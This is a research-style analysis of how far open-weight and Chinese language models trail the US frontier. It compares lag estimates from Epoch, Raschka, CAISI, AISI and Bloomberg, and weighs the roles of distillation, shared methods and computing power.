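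This rule makes a large difference for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 in Epoch's data, with a 90% interval from 148 to 159. If a model has to beat the leader's score outright, K2.6 had caught up with GPT-5 Pro but not with Gemini 3 Pro, which took the lead with 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so the lag is 153 days. But K2.6 was less than two points below Gemini 3 Pro and probably beat it in at least 5% of the samples. If it did, the lag is 130 days, counted from 11 December, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models replaced Gemini 3 Pro at the top. If K2.6 also came close enough to those models, the lag falls to 74 days.

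Epoch reports that the average lag would be six months instead of four if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher. The score gap fits the longer figure better. It averaged 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), and at the recent pace of 14 points a year, the frontier takes about seven months to rise that far. OpenAI took eight and a half months to make a gain of about the same size, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

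Epoch's earlier study, from October 2025, found an average lag of three months since January 2023. Epoch calls the new lag "slightly larger", but one extra month is weak evidence of a trend, because the first average covers 34 months and the second only five. Epoch also thinks its estimates of both the lag and the score gap may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the closed labs don't release all their best models.

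For Chinese models, Epoch AI used a simpler rule, treating scores within one ECI point as equal. From 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The lag was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. When the data ended in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI had released in April. The closest, Qwen3-Max, was 1.5 points short, so the lag by Epoch's rule was eight months.

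Chinese models lag by seven months and open-weight models by only three, even though the two groups overlap heavily. The lags differ partly because some of the best open-weight models of 2023 and 2024 came from Meta, an American company. The rest of the difference is probably due to how each estimate decides that a model has caught up. The open-weight estimate requires a match in only 5% of bootstrap samples, which is often easier to reach than the score within one point that the Chinese estimate requires.

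### One model, five answers

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the model had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that China lags by six to eight months, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the model was at least four months behind and more likely six.

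Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of method. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader first reached the follower's current score. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current score, which can only be forecast.

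Even the backward-looking gap has no single value, because scores rise in steps when new models come out. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and Claude Fable 5, which was 37 days old. Its lag is 49 days if we count from the last leader it passed and 37 days if we count from the first one still ahead. We can also fit a smooth trend line to each country's best scores and measure the time between the lines. scaling01 prefers this method because it depends less on individual release dates, but acknowledges that it can hide a real change of pace.

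In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available proprietary model matched or exceeded its score to the day the developer published the weights, not the day it announced the model. He uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index instead of the Intelligence Index, because the latter's tests change from version to version.

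| Method | Kimi K3's lag in months |
|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, neighbouring models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Intelligence Index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| Progress Index, first proprietary model to match it | 3.1 |
| ECI, neighbouring models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| ECI, trend lines | 6.1 |

Both ECI rows use a preliminary score of 155.5 that scaling01 calculated from the first available results.

The estimated gap depends more on the choice of index than on whether neighbouring models or trend lines are used to measure it. In July, agent tasks and short programming problems, which are strengths of K3, made up 58% of the Intelligence Index by weight. The ECI also covers hard mathematics, where K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. scaling01 regards the Intelligence Index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as a measure of general ability. If that is right, K3 was closer to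 the frontier in the work that most customers pay for than in the hardest reasoning.

Mowshowitz thinks K3 was closer to the frontier in post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, than in pretraining. This is one writer's judgement, but if he is right, the kind of training o1 made famous is no longer the main thing holding Moonshot back.

### A lag grows between releases

Raschka found that DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release, Kimi K3 95 days and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days. By 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because its score had not changed in the 29 days since Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

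This difference between release-day and daily figures helps explain why Raschka's lags look shorter than Epoch's. If a new open-weight model comes out every 60 days and each is 100 days behind on the day it appears, the lag grows to 160 days just before the next release. The daily average is then 130 days, but measuring only on release days gives 100.

K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag is also the low end of a range. It is counted from the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first proprietary model to match or exceed K3.1 Pro's score. K3.1 Pro scored higher than every earlier proprietary model, including Fable 5, released on 9 June. Counting from the last leading model it surpassed could make the lag as long as 148 days.

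On 3 December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The best Chinese open-weight model was about three months ahead of Ergo by this measure.

K3.1 Pro also provides a rough test of a forecast. In July, scaling01 used ECI trend lines to predict that a Chinese model would reach the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, with a 90% range of about 9 to 14 months. Fable 5 has almost the same ECI score as scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview, and K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index seven months after the Mythos announcement, well before the forecast date. But the forecast was about the ECI, on which Chinese models have done less well, so it may still prove right.

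### Does the catch-up time halve in each era?

Cloutier and colleagues think that no single set of benchmarks can measure several years of progress, because developers soon saturate each one. So they divide the history of language models into an early scaling era, a reasoning era and an agentic era, in which models carry out long tasks with tools. For each era they chose benchmarks that mattered at the time. On each benchmark they set the best result to 100, scaled the other results accordingly, and averaged the benchmarks with equal weight.

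At the start of the first era, Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a gap of 35.8 points. The reasoning era began with a 12.1-point gap between R1 and o1. These gaps come from different tests with different scales, so they can't be used to measure how much the initial gap shrank. Time is easier to compare. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open models have matched the first closed model of each era in half the time it took in the previous era.

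The table also includes a rough calculation, each catch-up time divided by the average time between frontier releases in that era. Cloutier and colleagues give those averages as 213, 120 and 51 days.

| Closed model | Open model that caught up | Time | Average release intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months | 2.4 |
| o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 update | 8.5 months | 2.2 |
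| Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 3.7 |

(The 17 months run from March 2023, when OpenAI began selling GPT-3.5 Turbo to software developers.)

Catch-up times clearly get shorter, but whether they halve depends on which models we compare. The time fell by 44% from o1-preview to Opus 4.5, but by only 29% if GPT-5.2 represents the agentic era. Cloutier and colleagues start that era with Opus 4.5 because most experts date it from that model's release, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on their own benchmarks. The first era is just as sensitive to the choice of model. DeepSeek-V3 came within 1.4 points of GPT-4o only seven and a half months after GPT-4o's release, less than half the time open models had needed to match GPT-3.5 Turbo.

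Three eras also give only two ratios, too few to establish a rule. Two more halvings from 4.8 months would cut the catch-up time to 1.2 months. Followers would then match each new model before the leaders released another, unless the leaders also sped up. The data are consistent with this but don't explain why it should happen.

The last column shows that open developers have needed between two and four release intervals to catch up in every era, with no sign of a decline. They now catch up with a given model sooner, but the leaders also replace their models sooner. Mowshowitz made the same point about K3, writing that it was fewer months behind than earlier models "but the months are denser now".

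### What government testers found

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs its own tests of Chinese models. It started with DeepSeek's models in September 2025. In November it judged Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model up to then, though still behind the leading American models. In April 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by about eight months.

CAISI's method resembles the ECI's, but it estimates a difficulty for each task instead of each benchmark and gives all tasks the same slope. It weights the five tested fields equally. A score 400 points higher means about ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

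DeepSeek's reported results put V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI, which committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some non-public ones, found it closer to GPT-5. V4 Pro solved 97% of one set of competition mathematics problems, against 100% for GPT-5.5, so a comparison based mainly on such problems would show almost no gap. But it solved only an estimated 32% of cybersecurity challenges, against 71% for GPT-5.5.

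Two months later, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Cloutier and colleagues reached the same result with different benchmarks, so this is one of the better-supported estimates of the lag. Z.ai itself placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of two months at most.

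Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months in comparable results for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only cybersecurity. AISI's researchers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 performed like the best models from four months earlier, and V4 Pro like one from five months earlier. The researchers also tested how far each model could get in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data on general ability that also show the lag narrowing over two years, to between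 four and eight months.

All the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched in AISI's tests came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. Kimi K3 had not matched those jumps by July. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It also failed to build an exploit that could run arbitrary code in any of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. The two institutes did not say how many months behind K3 was.

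### Why a percentage is not a lag

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put the gap between Chinese and American models at a record low of 6% in June 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). It had been 9% in May and had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a new low of around 3%.

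These numbers sound like near-equality, but the size of a percentage depends heavily on the scale:

| Models and test | Scores | Gap as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, competition mathematics | 97 and 100 | 3% |
| V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, cybersecurity challenges | 32 and 71 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro, ECI | 151.6 and 159.4 | 5% |
| The same ECI scores with 100 subtracted from each | 51.6 and 59.4 | 13% |

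The first two rows compare the same two models. Scores near a benchmark's maximum leave little room for a gap, however far apart the models are on harder work. The last two rows use the same results. The ECI's starting point is arbitrary, so Epoch could have set every score 100 points lower, which would make the percentage gap almost three times as large without any change in the models.

We can't convert a score gap into time without knowing how fast the leader's score has been rising. A 6% gap is a two-month lag if the leader gained that 6% in the last two months, but a one-year lag if the gain took a year. Bloomberg's falling percentages suggest that Chinese models were catching up on the tests it used, but they don't show how many months behind the models were.

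### Did China fall further behind in late 2026?

On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese developers may be up to nine months behind, and linked the lag to export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. This is not strong evidence that they are falling further behind, because nine months is the top of a range and only one month more than CAISI measured in April.

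By 8 December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all of the top ten places on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. The gap had been 12 points just over a month earlier, but the best American score had since risen by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

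Huxiu contrasts this with a gap of only four points in January. But Artificial Analysis has since introduced a new version of the index, which gives 60% of its weight to non-public questions and 55% to complex agent tasks. The four-point and 18-point gaps therefore come from different versions of the index, and some of the apparent widening is due to the new questions.

The increase from 12 points to 18 is more convincing, but it covers little more than a month, during which the American companies released several new models. Gaps are usually widest just after such releases, and o1's large lead of December 2024 shrank by more than half within five weeks. The next Chinese releases will show whether this gap shrinks too.

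### The direction since o1

The measures do not all cover the same period, and only some go back as far as R1 or o1-preview:

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, open-weight models | 3 months (2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (early 2026) | Held or slightly wider |
| ECI, Chinese models | 14 months (May 2024) | 8 months (December 2025) | Narrower than before o1 |
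| Cloutier and colleagues | 8.5 months (o1-preview) | 4.8 to 6 months | Narrower |
| Raschka, at release | 130 days (R1) | 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Narrower |
| AISI, cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months (2025) | 4 to 7 months (mid-2026) | Narrower |
| CAISI, overall | 8 months (April 2026) | 6 months (June 2026) | Narrower, over two months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | 10% to 15% (12-month average) | 6% (June 2026) | Narrower |
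| Intelligence Index | 12 points (about early November 2026) | 18 points (December 2026) | Wider |

The lag in months and the gap in points can move in opposite directions because the frontier is now advancing faster. When the ECI record rose by 6 points a year, a follower six months behind was 3 points short. At 14 points a year, the same lag is 7 points, so a developer could cut its lag from six months to four and still fall further behind in points. Open-weight and Chinese developers have probably kept up with the faster pace that began with the reasoning models, and on several measures they have shortened their lag a little. They have not caught up on any of the broad measures.

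## What decides who can catch up: known methods, copied outputs or computing power?

Computing power is the best single explanation of which developers can overtake OpenAI. Known methods and copied outputs mostly explain how the others stay close. Three companies have topped the ECI since o1-mini. By the central estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), each was using the equivalent of more than a million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, in December 2025. Meta had almost as much but has not led, so computing power alone isn't enough.

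### How methods leave a lab

Even if a lab keeps its papers and code secret, its ideas can spread when researchers talk or change jobs. In Schneider and Hauser's *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (2024), the podcaster Shawn Wang says unpublished ideas spread at San Francisco parties, where people who studied or worked together discuss their work. Staff who leave for competitors can't take their old employer's intellectual property, but they do take what they have learned.

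Wang's co-host, Alessio Fanelli, thought that ideas alone don't get a rival very far, because training a large model also takes engineers who know how to run huge numbers of chips together, and they learn much of this by doing it. His example was Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI but whose models, he said, had still not matched GPT-4. The missing know-how delayed Anthropic, but its Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 on the ECI just under a year after GPT-4's release, before the conversation appeared in August 2024.

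Methods like o1's can spread faster than that. Shayne Longpre, an MIT researcher quoted in Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*, points out that much recent progress comes from adding RL, fine-tuning or longer reasoning to a model the developer already has. A competitor copying such a step doesn't have to pretrain a new model first.

### What AlphaFold 2 tells us about copying

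Outsiders had nearly rebuilt an AI breakthrough from a rough description before. AlphaFold 2, made by Google's DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months. The team knew that AlphaFold 2 worked from the sequences of related proteins and roughly which kinds of component it had, but not its detailed architecture, training objective or training tricks. DeepMind published those on 15 July 2021, the day the team published its own model, RoseTTAFold.

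RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% for similarity to the real protein shapes in CASP14, a prediction contest, and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. (Epoch read both numbers off a chart.) RoseTTAFold may have needed only about half as much training compute, so its academic developers were not using more chips to make up for missing knowledge.

After the o1 announcement, OpenAI's rivals had about as much information as the academics had. DeepSeek released R1 130 days later and closed the gap completely in mathematics. In both cases the followers knew that the general approach worked. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile, a barrier that looks less daunting once somebody has broken it. But the academics were chasing a fixed target, whereas DeepSeek's target moved when OpenAI released o3 less than three months after R1.

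### Leaders learn from followers too

To catch up, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute needs something that helps it more than it helps the leader, and Epoch AI doubts that shared methods do. Leading labs read the academic literature, and OpenAI can study DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm and open-weight models. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, benefited from a numerical fix developed by MiniMax, a much smaller company.

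Some researchers have left OpenAI for the French company Mistral, but the richest labs can pay more and often hire from the others. Epoch estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Copying also takes time. If a training run lasts three months, the leader has three more months to improve even if the follower understands the new method on the first day. The follower usually needs longer because it has to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy complete training methods from their competitors.

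Epoch also looked to economics research for a rough estimate of such spillovers. One paper found that when firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's own market value rises by 2% to 3%. Market value is a poor stand-in for model ability, as Epoch admits, but this estimate gives no reason to think spillovers are large enough to offset a tenfold gap in compute.

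### What a distilled model inherits

A follower can also learn from the leader's model without understanding how the leader trained it. In the original sense of distillation, a student model learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The training program lowers

loss = − Σ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*)

where *p*(*v*) is the probability the teacher gives to token *v*, *q*(*v*) is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. A company that sells access to a model normally returns only the text, not the full set of probabilities. A rival can then train only on the token *w* that the teacher actually wrote, with the loss − log *q*(*w*).

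Suppose the teacher assigns 70% probability to "so" and 30% to "but". A student trained on the full probabilities gets both numbers from one example, while a student trained on text alone gets only one of the two words and needs many similar examples to learn how often each is appropriate. People now use "distillation" for both kinds of training.

DeepSeek tested how well reasoning transfers by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI compares four sizes with R1 itself:

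| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

For R1, the size column shows only the parameters it uses for each token. R1's total parameter count is about 21 times that of the largest student model in the table.

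Student models can learn competition mathematics very well from another model's outputs. The 7-billion-parameter student beats o1-preview's 44.6% on AIME. On GPQA Diamond, which also requires a lot of scientific knowledge, the same student scores slightly below GPT-4o, which wasn't a reasoning model. A rival that reports mostly mathematics scores can therefore seem to have copied much more ability than it has.

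### How much compute does copying save?

The pretraining compute saved by distilling R1 also depends on the test. Epoch finds that the saving was several-fold on GPQA Diamond and several orders of magnitude on MATH. That range is too wide to infer much about general ability, so Epoch looked for cases where a model had kept its abilities across many benchmarks.

Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it could have reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, judging by how quickly they respond. Yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Mini models are noticeably worse at recalling facts, though, which an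 ordinary chat may not reveal.

From this, Epoch guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. If it cut compute by a factor of four, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute could do about as much as one with 40% that didn't copy. That would be a big help, and it would favour the follower, because the leader has no stronger model to copy except its own.

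### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using Claude's outputs to train their own models, in violation of its terms. In the table, the exchange counts are Anthropic's. The token estimates assume 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the range that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert uses in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

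| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | Agentic reasoning, coding, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | Agentic coding, tool use |

Lambert considers the Moonshot and MiniMax amounts large enough to improve a model meaningfully, based on his work on Olmo 3, whose fine-tuning set had about 20 billion tokens. He thinks DeepSeek's use had a negligible effect on its next big model. That amount could still matter for a narrow skill, since DeepSeek had trained the small Qwen models on a similar number of tokens.

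Anthropic says it traced each campaign to the company behind it with high confidence, but outsiders can't check this from the published counts. Anthropic also competes with these companies and argues in the same post that the copying strengthens the case for restricting chip exports. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If accurate, this suggests that MiniMax found the copying useful.

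There is weak independent evidence of copying. Researchers have compared the words and phrases that different models overuse, and Epoch AI says the patterns could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Epoch isn't sure how much to trust this method.

The dispute grew over the rest of the year. In July, after American officials accused Moonshot of copying to build Kimi K3, researchers said they saw no evidence for the claim, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). In September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and others of copying (Moon, 2026, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI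 accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

China's commerce ministry rejected the agencies' claims as groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. In July, Beijing had already accused American companies of training on Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

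*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese models. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an article by the investor Sequoia Capital, reports that the American lab Thinking Machines pretrained its model Inkling itself but used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the fine-tuning. Moonshot publishes K2.5 for others to use, while OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit rivals from training on their outputs, which is an important legal difference.

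### Why copied outputs don't replace reinforcement learning

Even a rival with plenty of Claude's answers still has to do its own reinforcement learning. A method like GRPO needs attempts generated by the model being trained, or by a recent copy of it. If Claude wrote the attempts, the rival's model could learn to imitate good answers, but not which of its own habits lead to bad ones.

Lambert points out in Interconnects that generating those attempts uses most of the computing power in RL. This part of training has grown the most since o1, and a rival can't get it from someone else's model.

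Lambert's later *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* describes how developers usually use copied outputs. They use them early, to give a model its first examples of reasoning in an unfamiliar field such as research physics. Then they generate and filter more data, and improve the model with extensive RL. As developers have used more RL, the early examples have contributed a smaller share of the final performance. The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. Developers of open models have had trouble using the newest models as teachers, and a smaller one sometimes works better.

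Release dates also make some accusations less plausible. Lambert thinks Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 too late for it to have affected Kimi K3.

A model trained on a stronger model's outputs can, in principle, surpass it. Lambert believes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a smaller model than Opus, became Anthropic's best model partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. But Anthropic had direct access to Opus and plenty of compute for the rest of Sonnet's training. A commentator at Interconnected expects that losing all access to stronger models' outputs would set Chinese developers back temporarily, and that the setback would be worst for independent companies with no large parent business to supply data.

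### Is there a "secret sauce"?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effects of computing power, shared methods and private technique. They collected 809 models from between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, corrected for lucky guesses. For model *i*, released in period *t* by developer *j*, they estimated

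ln( *y*ᵢ / (1 − *y*ᵢ) ) = *β*₀ + *β*_c log₁₀(*c*ᵢ) + *δ*_t + *ν*_j + *ε*ᵢ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, where *y*ᵢ is the model's score. *c*ᵢ is the training compute, calculated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. *δ*_t is the progress that all developers share, *ν*_j is the developer's own technique, and *ε*ᵢ is whatever else is particular to the model.

The estimate for *β*_c is 0.789, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds by *e*^0.789, or 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%. Dividing any other effect in the equation by 0.789 and raising 10 to the result converts that effect into an equivalent multiple of compute. Shared progress between the first period and the last has an effect of 0.692, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5. A typical developer in early 2023 therefore needed 7.5 times as much compute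 to reach a given score as one in late 2024.

The same conversion gives each developer's efficiency relative to small developers:

| Developer | Effect | Standard error | Equivalent in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 60.5× |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10.5× |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 8.7× |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6.2× |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3× |

Microsoft does so well because it mostly trained small models that score highly for their size. For OpenAI, the standard error is almost as large as the effect, so an approximate 95% interval would run from a fifth as efficient as a small developer to more than 500 times as efficient. The study shows that some developers have an efficiency advantage of their own, but not whether OpenAI is one of them.

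### How the study divides up the credit

The share of the variation that compute "explains" depends on the order in which factors enter the regression, because developers with more compute also differ in other ways. Suppose compute explains 40% of the variation by itself but adds only 20% once the regression includes the developers. A Shapley decomposition averages over all orders, so with these two factors it would give compute 30%.

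Across all 809 models, the regression attributes 32% of the variation to compute. Unexplained differences between individual models make up 47%, and most of the remaining fifth is due to the developer. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute's share rises to 45%.

The study's best-known figure, that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, comes from a different calculation. Mertens and colleagues took the top-scoring model in the first period, Llama 2 70B, and in the last, GPT-4.5, and added up the terms of the equation for each. Compute made up 77% of the total for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds, to which the terms contributed as follows:

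| Source | Contribution to the gain |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's technique | +0.3 |
| Particular to the model | −1.3 |

Compute alone accounts for more than the whole gain. GPT-4.5 performed worse than expected for its size, judging by OpenAI's other models.

This comparison explains why the best models in 2025 were so far ahead of those in 2023, but not why one leading company was ahead of another on a given day. If two rivals have similar compute, even a small difference in technique could decide who leads.

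The compute figures are also uncertain. Companies don't publish them for models like GPT-4.5, so the researchers used outside estimates, which put GPT-4.5 at about 4×10²⁷ FLOP. That is eight times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, which came out later.

To test how much this matters, they repeated the analysis without those estimates. DeepSeek-V3 then became the top model, and compute still contributed the most to the gain, at 1.5 in log-odds against 0.7 for shared progress. But they put V3's training compute at about 6×10²⁵ FLOP, some 20 times the usual estimate, probably because they counted all of V3's parameters rather than only those it uses for each token. With the usual estimate and the same *β*_c, compute would contribute about 0.5, less than shared progress. Compute very probably drove the frontier in this period, but the data don't support a figure as precise as "80% to 90%".

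### Technique matters more below the frontier

Away from the frontier, technique can replace a lot of compute. In early 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to pass 15% on the adjusted test was Google's Flan-UL2, at 10^23.1 FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later passed the same mark with 10^21.4 FLOP, a fiftieth as much. The developers' own techniques and shared progress contributed about equally to the saving. If we include small developers, the compute needed fell by a factor of almost 8,000, though many of them fine-tuned models that others had already trained.

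Compute efficiency also varies a lot within a company. After allowing for developer and date, the model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as the one at the 10th. On a mathematics benchmark, the ratio was 186. This may help explain why a follower with a small budget can match last year's leader, especially in mathematics, but can't pass this year's leader.

The study provides little direct evidence about reasoning models. The researchers left out ten of them, including o1, because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. With these models included, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though compute remained the largest factor. We would expect this weaker dependence if o1 was partly a gain in technique. The researchers' compute formula doesn't measure RL, and their data end in March 2025, before xAI reported using as much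 compute for RL as for pretraining. So the study can't show whether more RL compute now brings a lead, or whether some developers are much better at RL than others.

### Who has the computing power

Epoch AI estimates the total compute that five American developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. It expresses each total as the number of H100 chips that would provide the same performance.

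| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% interval | Topped the ECI since o1-mini? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Yes |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Yes |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | No |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | No |

OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years. It committed to spending around $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Only part of that compute goes into better models, because OpenAI also serves about a billion people, which took around half its compute in 2025.

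Anthropic has been catching up with OpenAI in compute spending. Its compute and infrastructure costs in the third quarter of 2026 were about $9.9 billion, 58% of its revenue and 382% more than a year earlier, according to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026). OpenAI's $50 billion averages $12.5 billion a quarter, so Anthropic was spending roughly 80% as much. Anthropic had spent $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

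The same money buys some labs more compute than others. Anthropic told investors that its short-term compute costs significantly more than compute under multi-year contracts, Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Anthropic has now committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and largely because of them it owned more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google also rents compute to other companies and uses it for other products, which is why the estimate for DeepMind is so uncertain.

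### China's shortage of chips

Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. American export controls limit which chips Chinese developers can buy, and Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, makes weaker ones. Its Ascend 910C has about 76% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 each have about 2.5 times the H100's performance.

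Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings and estimated how much heat these could remove, which gave them an estimate of how much power the servers could draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. The operating buildings probably hold the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

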